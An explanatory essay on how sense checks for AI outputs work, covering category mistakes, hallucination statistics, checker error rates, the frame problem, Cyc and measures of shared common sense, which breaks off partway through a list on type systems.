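# Checking whether an AI system's outputs make sense

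## What does it mean for an output to make sense?

A sense check accepts or rejects an output based on whether it makes sense, regardless of whether it is true. People do this mostly without noticing, but somebody has to build the check into a machine. Engineers and researchers have tried to do so with the type systems of programming languages, tests for contradiction, formal proofs, stores of everyday knowledge, and AI models that judge the output of other AI models. These methods detect different faults because "making sense" covers several properties, and an output can have some without the others.

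*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes an experiment on how people and language models sort events, in which the phrase "chilling a drink using" ends with "ice", "snow", "fire", "yesterday" or "onto". Ice is the ordinary case. Snow is improbable, since few people keep any at hand, but physically possible. Fire is impossible because a flame heats what it touches. Ending the phrase with "yesterday" produces a category mistake, which is a grammatical sentence that applies a predicate (an expression such as "is asleep" or "chills the drink") to the wrong kind of thing. The phrase needs a physical thing or substance, and a day is neither. "Onto" doesn't name anything, so ending the phrase with it is ungrammatical.

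These cases are harder to separate than the example suggests. The refrigerators in many camper vans run on a gas flame, so people do, indirectly, chill drinks using fire. Hu and colleagues concede that another item in the experiment, "washing your hair with a rainbow", could violate either a fact about the world or the verb's requirement for a liquid. They also note that, with effort, a reader can make sense of "levitating a feather using the number five" by supposing that "the number five" is a particular hair dryer in a set. Reinterpreting a word to fit its predicate in this way is called coercion. A phrase is anomalous if it is odd when read alone but interpretable in a suitable context, and pure nonsense if readers can supply no such context.

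### Six things a check may test

The five endings differ in grammar, category and likelihood. A longer output, or one that answers a question, can go wrong in other ways too. The table lists six tests, each with an example output that fails it but passes all the tests in the rows above.

| Test | Question | An output that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Do the words form a sentence of the language? | "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" |
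| Fit of categories | Does each predicate apply to the right kind of thing? | "The number two is blue" |
| Consistency | Could all the parts be true together? | "The bill has only two items, $40 and $60, and their sum is $90" |
| Plausibility | Could this happen in the world as it is, and how likely is it? | "He put an elephant into the fridge" |
| Fit to the purpose | Does the output do what the request asked for? | "Sally has a favourite university", as the reason why Sally is jumping up and down |
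| Truth | Is it so? | "03-07", as the birthday of a man born in autumn |

*Syntactic Structures* (Chomsky, 1957) compares "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky called both nonsensical, but said that any speaker of English recognises that only the first is grammatical. Speakers read the first with normal sentence intonation and the second with a falling tone on each word, as if reading a list. A grammar checker will therefore pass a great deal of nonsense. It may also pass sentences that only look like nonsense. In 1985 a competition at Stanford University invited entrants to give Chomsky's grammatical sentence a meaning in at most 100 words of prose, and one of them wrote about flower bulbs lying dormant in winter.

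Negation gives a reason to distinguish category mistakes, such as "The number two is blue", from plain falsehoods, although some philosophers simply call them false. Negating a false sentence normally produces a true and unremarkable one, as when "2 + 2 = 5" becomes "2 + 2 is not 5". But "The number two isn't blue" still sounds wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* points out. The oddness also depends on context, since "That is green" is fine if the speaker is pointing at a pen and odd if the subject of conversation is the number two. The encyclopedia entry offers no definition of a category mistake, because every candidate it considers is too vague, catches the wrong sentences or assumes a disputed theory. It identifies category mistakes by their likeness to clear examples. Finding them by machine requires something more explicit, such as a list of the kinds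 of thing that each predicate accepts.

A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together in at least one possible situation. The bill in the table is inconsistent because 40 and 60 cannot add up to 90. Statements can be consistent in this strict sense and still not make sense. *Does It Make Sense?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of everyday statements, some that make sense and some that don't. One that doesn't is "I'm too full for lunch, so I'm going to eat more". It sounds like a contradiction, but a person could say it and do it, so it is implausible rather than inconsistent.

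Plausibility comes in degrees, and it depends on details that a sentence leaves out. The example of the elephant in the fridge also comes from Wang and colleagues. They asked for a choice between two similar sentences, one about putting a turkey in the fridge and the other about an elephant, because an unstated detail can easily overturn a judgment about a single sentence. The elephant might be a toy, for example. But a checker in a working system usually has to judge one output at a time, with no sensible alternative to compare it to.

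An output can be grammatical, consistent, plausible and true but still useless. Sosa and Ullman (2022), in *Type theory in human-like learning and inference*, describe a study in which Sally, who hopes to enter her favourite university, opens a letter and jumps up and down. Adults and children aged four to eight dismissed answers such as "Sally has a favorite university" when the question was why she jumped. That statement is true in the story but does not explain the jumping. Sosa and Ullman's own example is that "after 4pm" does not answer the question of what someone would like to eat. The case of Sally also shows that the tests do not form a sequence in which passing one means passing all the earlier ones, because an output can be true without serving its purpose.

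The birthday example is real. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth, in the form day-month and only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. Each reply has the right format, names a possible birthday and answers the question, so only information about Kalai can show that a single reply is wrong. Comparing the replies shows that at least two are wrong, because they all differ. A sense check therefore excludes truth, but may include any of the other five tests. None of the six tests covers safety, since accurate and relevant instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house pass them all.

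### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or fragments of words). Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it until it predicts a very large body of existing text well. Then, in post-training, they refine it, often to reduce false statements.

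Statistical models can learn grammar in this way. Chomsky had argued that any such model would have to treat his two strings as equally remote from English, since neither had occurred before. In 2000 Fernando Pereira of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text, and it made the scrambled string about 200,000 times less probable than the grammatical one. Current models rarely produce ungrammatical text unless the system running them malfunctions. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) reports that on 20 February 2024 a bug affected the step at which ChatGPT chooses its tokens, and users received word sequences that made no sense. In August 2025 a faulty configuration led Claude to produce Thai or Chinese characters in some replies to English prompts, as well as obvious syntax errors, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent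 issues*.

Fluent text can fail the other tests because training rewards a model for predicting text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish between using a model to predict text and using it to generate text. A good predictor treats both "sandwich" and "salad" as likely after "tuna", but a generated statement about what somebody ate is true only if it names what they ate. In his essay *Automation and Validation*, John Cook calls the results of AI systems "plausible by construction".

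Spelling follows patterns that recur millions of times, so a model learns them, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate the resulting errors with an old statistical method, which uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. They argue that models still guess after post-training because most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score.

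Other errors occur even though the prompt contains all the information needed. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model also from around the start of 2025, writes out its reasoning before answering. It spelled the word and counted one D. This suggests that better models can avoid this sort of error, but more reasoning won't help a model give a birthday it has never seen.

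In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) describe the gap between fluency and sense as one between formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. They judged the models of that time surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional competence. Models have improved a great deal since, so the distinction has held up better than the assessment. Formal competence can also include more than grammar. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts the meanings of words as part of it, which would make at least some category mistakes failures of formal competence.

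### What a checker is, and how it can err

An output *x* has a context *c*, which consists of the request, any instructions, and any documents or data the checker receives. A checker is a function *C*(*x*, *c*) that returns accept, reject or undecided.

Judging whether an output makes sense requires context, because the same output can be right in one context and wrong in another. Kalai and colleagues, whose framework also divides the responses to each prompt into valid ones and errors, give the example of "his mind". It correctly completes "He lost it and was completely out of…" but is an error after "She lost it and was completely out of…". Sometimes the checker doesn't have the context it needs. For example, a user might ask about phones, meaning landlines, and get an answer about mobile phones. Nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake. A checker can return "undecided"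 when it can tell that it lacks information, but in the phone example it may not be able to tell.

Producing text and checking it are related tasks, and Kalai and colleagues prove a link between them. They turn a language model into a simple checker that accepts a response when the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They then test this checker on a mixture, half valid responses and half random errors, and show that

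error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in checking − *v*/*e* − *δ*

Here *v* is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, *e* is the smallest number of erroneous ones, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies at the threshold. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small. A birthday prompt has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so *v*/*e* is about 0.5%. If judging by the model's probabilities gets a quarter of the mixture wrong, then, ignoring *δ*, about half of what the model writes will be wrong. So a checker for such facts needs information from a source other than the model's own probabilities.

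A checker can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance passes an output that makes no sense, and a false rejection blocks one that does. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 make sense. A checker that accepts all of them without examining them makes 100 false acceptances, and one that rejects them all makes 900 false rejections.

| | Output makes sense (900) | Output makes no sense (100) |
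|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | Correct acceptance. Always accepting: 900. Always rejecting: 0 | False acceptance. Always accepting: 100. Always rejecting: 0 |
| **Checker rejects** | False rejection. Always accepting: 0. Always rejecting: 900 | Correct rejection. Always accepting: 0. Always rejecting: 100 |

A checker that accepts everything gives the right verdict 90% of the time, but the user still has the same 1,000 outputs and doesn't know which 100 are bad. A checker that rejects everything lets no nonsense through, but it also blocks the 900 sensible outputs. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood. A checker that always returns "undecided" likewise never gives a wrong verdict. A single accuracy figure can therefore hide a worthless checker. A useful report gives the share of senseless outputs that the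 checker accepts, the share of sensible outputs that it rejects, and how often it declines to decide.

A checker's usefulness also depends on how common nonsense is. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 outputs make no sense, and a checker correctly judges 90% of the nonsensical outputs and 90% of the sensible ones. It will catch 9 of the 10 but also block 99 sensible outputs, so about eleven out of every twelve rejections will be mistakes. Since current models seldom write outright nonsense, a checker for it needs a very high threshold for rejecting outputs, or most of its alarms will be false.

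### Who needs sense checks

Ordinary users have difficulty spotting wrong answers because they read like right ones. Someone who asks for a birthday usually does not know it, and so would have trouble noticing an error. After a false rejection, the user loses some time or has to repeat the question, but a false acceptance may never be noticed.

Developers need checks earlier, when they choose text for training. Large collections contain many errors, and Kalai and colleagues list copying these errors as one reason models state falsehoods. A developer with more text than they can use can discard some good pages, but a filter that rejects odd sentences will remove a disproportionate amount of poetry, jokes and fiction.

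In automated systems, a program may act on an output before any person reads it. Cook argues that an AI system that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if someone can identify the other 10%. He recommends consistency checks, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. He considers these checks easy to build and necessary, but not sufficient. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A bad suggestion from a recommendation engine occasionally loses a sale, but an error in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system can kill people.

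People who supervise AI models get more output than they can read. A checker can direct their attention to the doubtful part, but each false rejection wastes some of that attention. A false acceptance can do more harm than having no check at all if the supervisor takes "accepted" to mean true or safe.

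## Why is common sense hard to write down?

A machine needs some everyday knowledge to judge whether an output is plausible. One of the oldest proposals in artificial intelligence was to write this knowledge down in logic. McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences in a formal language and deduce further facts from them. By his definition, a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of the facts it already has and those people give it.

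McCarthy's example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. He wrote 16 premises for the problem. Some are particular facts, such as *at*(*car*, *home*), and others are general rules. One rule is that the man can drive from one place to another if he is in the car, the car is at the first place, and both places are in the same drivable area. The program should use these premises to deduce an instruction to walk to the car.

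General rules spare the author from storing every fact separately. In a county with *n* places, the single rule about driving replaces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 sentences of the form "it is possible to drive between this place and that one", or 4,950 sentences for 100 places. McCarthy pointed out that people do not carry such lists in memory.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked the example in the discussion of the paper. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, and pointed out that the right action depends on when the man has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes, "among thousands of other things". He also asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few it needed. McCarthy replied that he had designed the example to study a kind of reasoning, and that solving the conceptual difficulties at this small scale would make it easy to add complexity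 later. Adding complexity has not been easy, but he was right that small examples contain the difficulties, since all the obstacles below arise with two or three objects.

### What an action leaves unchanged

The man's plan works only if his car is still at home after he walks to it. No premise connects walking with the car's location, but a human reader does not notice that one is missing. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave the name "frame problem" to the difficulty of describing the effects of actions in logic without also writing a large number of formulas about what the actions do not affect.

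The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

- After someone paints *x* with colour *c*, the colour of *x* is *c*.
- After someone moves *x* to position *p*, the position of *x* is *p*.

Suppose that object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would expect a blue object in the garden. But if our only rules are that painting an object gives it the new colour and moving it puts it in the new place, they imply only that A is in the garden, because moving an object might also change its colour. We can fix this by adding two frame axioms, which are formulas about what an action leaves unchanged. The axioms here are that moving an object preserves its colour and painting it preserves its position.

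This remedy soon requires a large number of formulas. With 10 actions and 20 properties, there are 200 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes two properties, the author needs 20 formulas for the changes and 180 frame axioms for everything else. Adding an eleventh action that also changes two properties means writing another 18 frame axioms. According to the encyclopedia entry, *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *MN* frame axioms, because most actions leave most properties unchanged.

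People seem to rely on one general rule, which is that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. In most later work on the frame problem, researchers have tried to state the rule in logic, which is difficult because nobody can list its exceptions in advance.

### Exceptions and indirect effects

McCarthy's driving rule can fail even when all its conditions hold. If the car has a flat tyre, for example, the program will wrongly conclude that the man can drive to the airport. The programmer can add a condition about tyres, but the battery could also be dead, the tank empty, the key missing, the road flooded or the drive blocked. The list of possible exceptions has no natural end, which is known as the qualification problem.

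A longer list also makes it harder to reach an answer, because the program has to establish every condition before concluding that the man can drive. If it has no information about the battery, it cannot conclude anything, although a person would assume that the battery works. A sense checker with a short list will accept plans that cannot work, but lengthening the list makes it reject workable plans or return "undecided" nearly every time.

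The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard and must then update its records. The cup's location has changed, but the teapot's location and the room temperature have not. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, even though the robot never touched it. The usual shortcut, which Yale AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, is to change only the records the program has identified as out of date. This saves a lot of computation, but the robot may still have the spoon recorded as being in the cupboard.

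An author might try to fix this with a general rule that anything inside a container is where the container is. This rule is true, but it doesn't settle what happens to the spoon, because it would also hold if the spoon had stayed in the cupboard and was no longer in the cup. To get the expected answer, the author must add that moving a container moves its contents, then handle exceptions such as a cup that tips over or a spoon on a chain.

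### Conclusions that a program can withdraw

Rules with open-ended exceptions do not fit into classical logic because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. For example, the premises "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies. If we add "Tweety is a penguin" and "no penguin flies", the premises still imply that Tweety flies, but they now also imply that Tweety does not fly. This makes them inconsistent, and in classical logic every statement follows from inconsistent premises.

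Default reasoning avoids this by making the first rule weaker. In the version that McCarthy developed, called circumscription, the rule becomes "a bird flies unless it is abnormal", and the program assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. The inference then has two stages:

1. The program knows only that Tweety is a bird. Nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal, so the program concludes that Tweety flies.
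2. It learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. Tweety must now be an abnormal bird, so the program withdraws the conclusion.

The author does not have to list exceptions such as ostriches, birds with broken wings or birds in small cages beforehand. The same device seems to suit the law of inertia. An action preserves a property unless something abnormal happens, and the program assumes as few abnormal events as it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint, which is an exception to the rule that moving an object preserves its colour. An author who thinks of this exception later can add it then, and the program can still draw ordinary conclusions in the meantime.

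### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and McDermott showed in 1987 that these simple defaults can also permit outcomes that nobody intended. In their scenario, somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred, who is alive at the start. Under the rules, loading the gun makes it loaded, shooting Fred with a loaded gun kills him, and everything else stays the same by default. Everyone expects Fred to die, but the rules also allow an outcome in which he survives.

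| | At the start | After loading | After waiting | After shooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended outcome** | Fred alive, gun unloaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred dead |
| **Unintended outcome** | Fred alive, gun unloaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded | Fred alive |

Loading changes the state of the gun in both outcomes, as the rules require. Apart from that change, each outcome has one exception to the law of inertia. In the intended outcome, Fred dies when the gun fires. In the unintended one, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot does nothing and Fred's survival needs no exception. Circumscription excludes an outcome only if another outcome has some but not all of the same exceptions and no others, so neither outcome here excludes the other. A program may only conclude what is true in all the remaining outcomes,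 so it cannot conclude that Fred is dead.

One early repair was to prefer outcomes in which exceptions happen as late as possible. This rules out the unintended outcome, in which the gun unloads before the shot. But it gives poor results when a program reasons backwards. If a car is parked in the morning and gone in the evening, the program would conclude that it was stolen at the last possible moment.

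Later formalisms tie changes to causes. A property changes only if some rule identifies an action that causes the change, and since no rule gives waiting any effect, the gun stays loaded. Raymond Reiter found a compact way to write this, with one formula for each property that covers every way the property can change. For the shooting scenario the formulas are:

- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading, or the gun was already loaded and the action was not unloading.
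- Fred is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before it and the action was not shooting with a loaded gun.

Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when it fires, and Fred dies. In the example with 10 actions and 20 properties, 20 formulas of this kind replace the 180 frame axioms, although each formula is longer. A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless calls the technical form of the frame problem "more-or-less solved".

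Shanahan and Hayes (1998) disagreed about what the scenario showed. Murray Shanahan, who worked on these formalisms, held that any solution to the frame problem has to handle it. Hayes thought the unintended outcome was a reasonable conclusion from so little information. If people see someone take a loaded gun behind a curtain, and the gun then fails to fire, they infer that someone unloaded it there. He also imagined a gun that works only while its wick is wet with acetone. Such a gun fits the usual axioms, but waiting too long disables it.

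Reiter's formula excludes the acetone gun, but only because its author has asserted that nothing except unloading can unload a gun. This supports both men's views. The later formalisms let a program draw the conclusions its author intended, as Shanahan wanted, but they do not provide the knowledge of guns, metal and bullets that makes the author's assertion correct.

### Naive physics and its critics

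Hayes had been calling for that knowledge since the late 1970s, in a programme he named naive physics. He wanted researchers to write down, in logic, what ordinary people know about the physical world, such as how liquids spread, what containers hold, and why things fall. The theory was to cover the whole range of everyday phenomena, with many axioms about each concept. He wanted them to postpone writing programs because he believed the pressure to get a program working led them to formalise only the few facts a demonstration required.

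Hayes worked out one part in detail, a theory of liquids. Liquids are hard to describe because they merge and divide, so it is often unclear which "thing" has moved. He described them partly by the spaces they occupy, such as the inside of a cup. He also replaced the sequence of momentary situations used in earlier work with "histories", which are pieces of space and time with natural boundaries. Two histories that never touch cannot affect each other, so the theory doesn't need a separate rule saying that filling a cup in the kitchen leaves the garden unchanged.

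McDermott had supported this programme, but he turned against it in 1987 in *A Critique of Pure Reason*. Researchers who write down knowledge before they have a program that uses it need another way to check that it is correct, and the available test was whether the expected conclusions followed from the axioms by deduction. McDermott argued that this test only works if a large part of everyday reasoning is deductive, and he thought very little of it is. People make plans that might fail, and they guess at explanations for what they see. He did not think default logics rescued the programme, and the Yale shooting problem was part of his evidence. He concluded that nobody could say what the axioms were supposed to achieve without an account of how a program would use them.

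Ernest Davis of New York University continued to work in logic but with a smaller goal. In *The Naive Physics Perplex* (1998), he compared Hayes's single large theory with research on microworlds, which each cover a small range of phenomena. The aim of this research is to justify the conclusions people draw about such phenomena, whether or not they reach them by logic. That answers part of McDermott's objection, because axioms can show that a conclusion is correct even if no one deduced it, but they help less when a program has to find the conclusion itself.

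Microworlds are more promising for checking answers than for producing them, since a checker already has a conclusion to examine, but their coverage is limited. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that AI had succeeded only in areas where someone could decide in advance which facts could be relevant, and ordinary conversation is not one of them. A microworld of solid objects could be enough to check a plan for stacking boxes, but it would not cover an instruction to stack them where the landlord won't complain.

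### What the Cyc project built

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to supply everyday knowledge on a much larger scale, which his team entered by hand in a logical language. Lenat expected it to help with a weakness of the expert systems of the time, programs that applied rules obtained from specialists. These programs could do well within their speciality but fail absurdly just outside it, partly because no specialist had thought to mention the obvious. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, give two examples of the facts Cyc was meant to supply: people who die stay dead, and you can't pick something up unless you are near it.

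Cyc grew to contain millions of such items. By 2019 it also had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, because a single general deduction method would have been too slow. The team divided the knowledge into contexts and required consistency only within each one, so the facts of a story, for example, could differ from the facts of the world. In 2019 Lenat published an article on complex inferences that Cyc could draw about *Romeo and Juliet*.

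Brachman and Levesque conclude that neither Cyc nor the related work in logic led to a robust system that regularly showed common sense. Their evidence is that no such system has appeared. This is weaker evidence than a failed test would be, but it carries some weight after more than three decades of work. They compare such systems to calculators. The user supplies the facts and the question, and the system returns an inference, but only the user knows the reason for asking.

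Both men made their careers in the logical study of knowledge, and they defend much of it. They expect Cyc's contents to remain useful, but they think it was a mistake to treat a store of facts as the whole of common sense. They describe common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively for practical purposes, which includes noticing when something unusual happens, finding the relevant experience and giving up when an approach isn't working. A checker needs less than this because it has no goals to pursue, but it still has to find the facts that bear on the output it is checking.

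Bar-Hillel also asked this question, and philosophers later treated it as a wider version of the frame problem. Jerry Fodor argued that anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action, so no one can set limits in advance on what is relevant. The difficulty is knowing which facts to look for, not finding them quickly. A search engine can retrieve every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but someone must first realise that bananas and mandolins matter. Dreyfus argued that writing rules for what is relevant in each context leaves the same problem, because the program must then recognise the context, and to do that it must know which features are relevant.

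People also overlook relevant facts, for example when they are learning chess, so a useful program doesn't have to find every one. Fodor accepted that human reasoning has limits but replied that this doesn't explain where to put a machine's limits. Brachman and Levesque wrote before current language models, which acquire much everyday knowledge from text and so avoid much of the labour of entering it by hand, as was done for Cyc. A model can still fail to use what it has learned. Asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, for example, a model may recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

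### Why people overlook the difficulty

Everyday knowledge is tacit: people use it without putting it into words, and often without being aware that they have it. Hayes discussed the example of a loaded gun left on a table. People are sure that it stays loaded, apparently just because nothing happens to it. He then suggested replacing the gun with a cup and the bullet with solid carbon dioxide, or imagining a paper gun with a bullet made of ice. Waiting makes a difference in these cases, so the original judgement must have depended on knowledge about metal, about solid objects not passing through walls, and about what evaporates at room temperature. Few people could have listed these facts before seeing the altered examples.

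Common sense is hard to collect by asking people for it. Someone who describes how to make tea will mention the kettle and the cup but not that the cup must be the right way up. The omission doesn't confuse human listeners, so the speaker never learns of it. Someone who writes axioms leaves similar gaps and usually finds them only when a program draws an absurd conclusion.

Written text has similar gaps, because writers leave out what they expect readers to know and report what is unusual. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme found in 2013 that "murdered" appeared far more often than "breathed" in a large collection of text from the web, although breathing is much more common. They called this reporting bias. It makes word counts an unreliable measure of how often events happen. Text does contain indirect evidence of what it omits, since stories make sense only if their characters breathe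 and their cups are upright, and a language model can learn from this evidence. But how often a statement appears is a poor guide to how obvious or widely known it is.

### How widely do people share common sense?

All these projects assume that nearly everyone shares a body of everyday knowledge. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania tested this assumption in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024). According to *Commonsensicality*, a summary from Watts's laboratory, CSSLab, they asked 2,046 people to rate claims from a collection of 4,407. Each person received 50 claims at random and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

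The measure combines the two answers. If a share *p* of the raters agrees with a claim, then

consensus = 2 × |*p* − ½|

Consensus is 0 if the raters split evenly and 1 if they all agree or all disagree. Awareness is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes. The score of a claim, which Whiting and Watts call its commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

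In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) work through the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of 22 raters, 19 agreed with the claim, which gives a consensus of 0.73, and 21 expected most people to agree, which gives an awareness of 0.95. The claim's overall score is 0.83. A narrow majority lowers the score sharply. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 raters agreed, which gives a consensus of 0.14.

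People also receive a score, based on how often they agree with the majority and how often they correctly predict the majority's view. According to Penn Today, age, education and political leaning had no significant influence on this score, but people who were better at reading others' thoughts tended to score higher. Among the claims, plain factual ones about the physical world scored highest, and Nguyen and colleagues report that facts scored an average of 9.4 percentage points higher than opinions.

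Whiting and Watts measured collective common sense by asking how large a share *p* of the population gives the same responses to a share *q* of the claims. If everyone shared most of their common sense, *p* would stay high as *q* grew. Each person had rated only 50 claims, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the 102,300 ratings to predict the missing ones, then used a sample of 50 claims to look for groups of like-minded people. According to Liu's (2024) reading group slides, *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, about 8% of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared half of them. Liu adds that these figures are probably overestimates, because the model tended to predict too much agreement.

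Whiting told Penn Today that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own". The results support this for the claims in the study, but 31% of those came from political campaign emails and collections of aphorisms, where disagreement is unsurprising. The sample of 50 also covered the whole range from contested claims to obvious ones. Every claim was one that somebody had thought worth writing down or had produced when asked, so the collection probably contains too little of the tacit knowledge Hayes had in mind. The study shows that a researcher's own sense of the obvious is an unreliable guide to other people's, especially on social matters, but it gives no reason to think that people disagree about whether bullets evaporate. The raters all lived in the United States, and agreement across countries could well be lower.

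Nguyen and colleagues put the same two questions to 35 language models and compared the answers with the human majority. The models averaged 71.9%, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, reached 82.3%. To compare a model with a person, the researchers scored both on the 50 claims that the person had rated. Mixtral-8x22B beat 64.5% of the participants, but 25 models fell below the human median. Within model families, scores rose by 8.6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Scores did not correlate significantly with how much users liked a model's replies in general.

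Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to current systems. A low score also does not necessarily mean poor judgement. Claude 3 Opus lost credit for rejecting the claim about showing up, even though it correctly predicted that most people would accept it. Nguyen and colleagues consider this appropriate because they define common sense as whatever a community holds in common, with no answer key. That definition suits a question about manners better than one about whether a spoon moves with its cup. Almost all the models scored markedly higher when the researchers counted only factual claims or claims about the physical world, the areas where people also agree most.

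## Can types and categories separate sense from nonsense?

A checker can reject "chilling a drink using yesterday" without a theory of heat, using only the facts that yesterday is a day and that people chill drinks with physical things or substances. Recording such facts looks much easier than formalising what people know about liquids or loaded guns. An author gives each name a sort, which is the kind of thing it stands for, and each predicate a signature, which lists the sorts it accepts. A program can then compare the sorts with the signatures.

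### Category mistakes in philosophy

Philosophers took up restrictions of this kind because of a paradox about sets. The set of all cats is not a cat, so it is not a member of itself. The paradox concerns the set of all sets that, like this one, are not members of themselves. If it is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is. Bertrand Russell's solution was a theory of types, in which it is meaningless to say either that a set is a member of itself or that it is not, so the paradox cannot be stated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this suggested that other grammatical sentences might also be meaningless because they confuse types, and that exposing the confusion might make some philosophical puzzles disappear.

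In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Ludwig Wittgenstein tried to draw a limit to the expression of thoughts. He wrote that to understand a proposition "means to know what is the case, if it is true" (English translation, Wittgenstein Project online edition). A person can therefore understand a proposition without knowing whether it is true, which is also the idea behind a sense check. Wittgenstein thought that most philosophical questions can't be answered because they don't make sense.

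Gilbert Ryle, who coined the term "category mistake", used category mistakes to work out what categories there are. "Saturday is in bed" is a category mistake and "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is not, so Saturday and Ryle must belong to different categories. In *The Concept of Mind* he called the theory that mind and body are separate things one big category mistake. That claim is far more contentious than the one about Saturday, because people who hold the theory believe they understand it.

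Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with a category mistake. In the encyclopedia's entry on the subject, Ofra Magidor reviews several answers. The most popular is that category mistakes are meaningless, but this makes it hard to explain why a sentence such as "That is green" is odd only in some contexts, although it has the same meaning in all of them. It is also hard to explain how "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" can make sense as a whole if the words after "that" mean nothing.

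Other philosophers hold that category mistakes are meaningful but neither true nor false. This conflicts with two common principles, that a statement is true exactly when things are as it says and that it is false exactly when they are not. Suppose "two is green" is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, two is not green. Since it is not false, it is not the case that two is not green. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone who takes this view has to give up at least one of the principles.

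Category mistakes sound odd in a way that equally obvious falsehoods, such as "2 + 2 = 5", do not. This counts against the view that category mistakes are simply false, and inappropriate to say only because an obvious falsehood tells the listener nothing.

A more recent approach compares category mistakes to sentences such as "George stopped smoking", which presupposes that George used to smoke. "Two is green" presupposes that two has a colour. This explains why "Two is not green" sounds just as odd, and why "If numbers have colours, then the number two is green" does not. Magidor argues that "is prime" does not always require a number. If a mathematician explains that polynomials can also be prime or composite and then calls one prime, the listener will follow without difficulty. A checker whose signature for "is prime" listed only numbers would reject the remark.

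### From one type to many

The logician Richard Montague developed a way to translate English sentences into logic by rule. His system has one type, *e*, for all entities and another, *t*, for propositions. Moot and Retoré (2016), in *Natural Language Semantics and Computability*, explain why a single type for entities is not enough, using sentences about barking. The system gets stricter and then looser in four stages:

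1. With one type, "barked" is a function of type *e* → *t*, which takes an entity and returns a proposition. The table is an entity, so *barked*(*the table*) has type *t*. The system accepts "the table barked" just as it accepts "the dog barked".
2. The author replaces *e* with sorts such as *dog*, *human* and *artifact*, and gives "barked" the type *dog* → *t*. The table has the sort *artifact*, which is not *dog*, so the function cannot apply to it and the sentence has no translation.
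3. If *poodle* is a sort of its own, "the poodle barked" now fails too. The author therefore declares that *poodle* is a subsort of *dog*. The general rule is that if *f* has type *A* → *B*, and *u* belongs to a subsort of *A*, then *f*(*u*) has type *B*.
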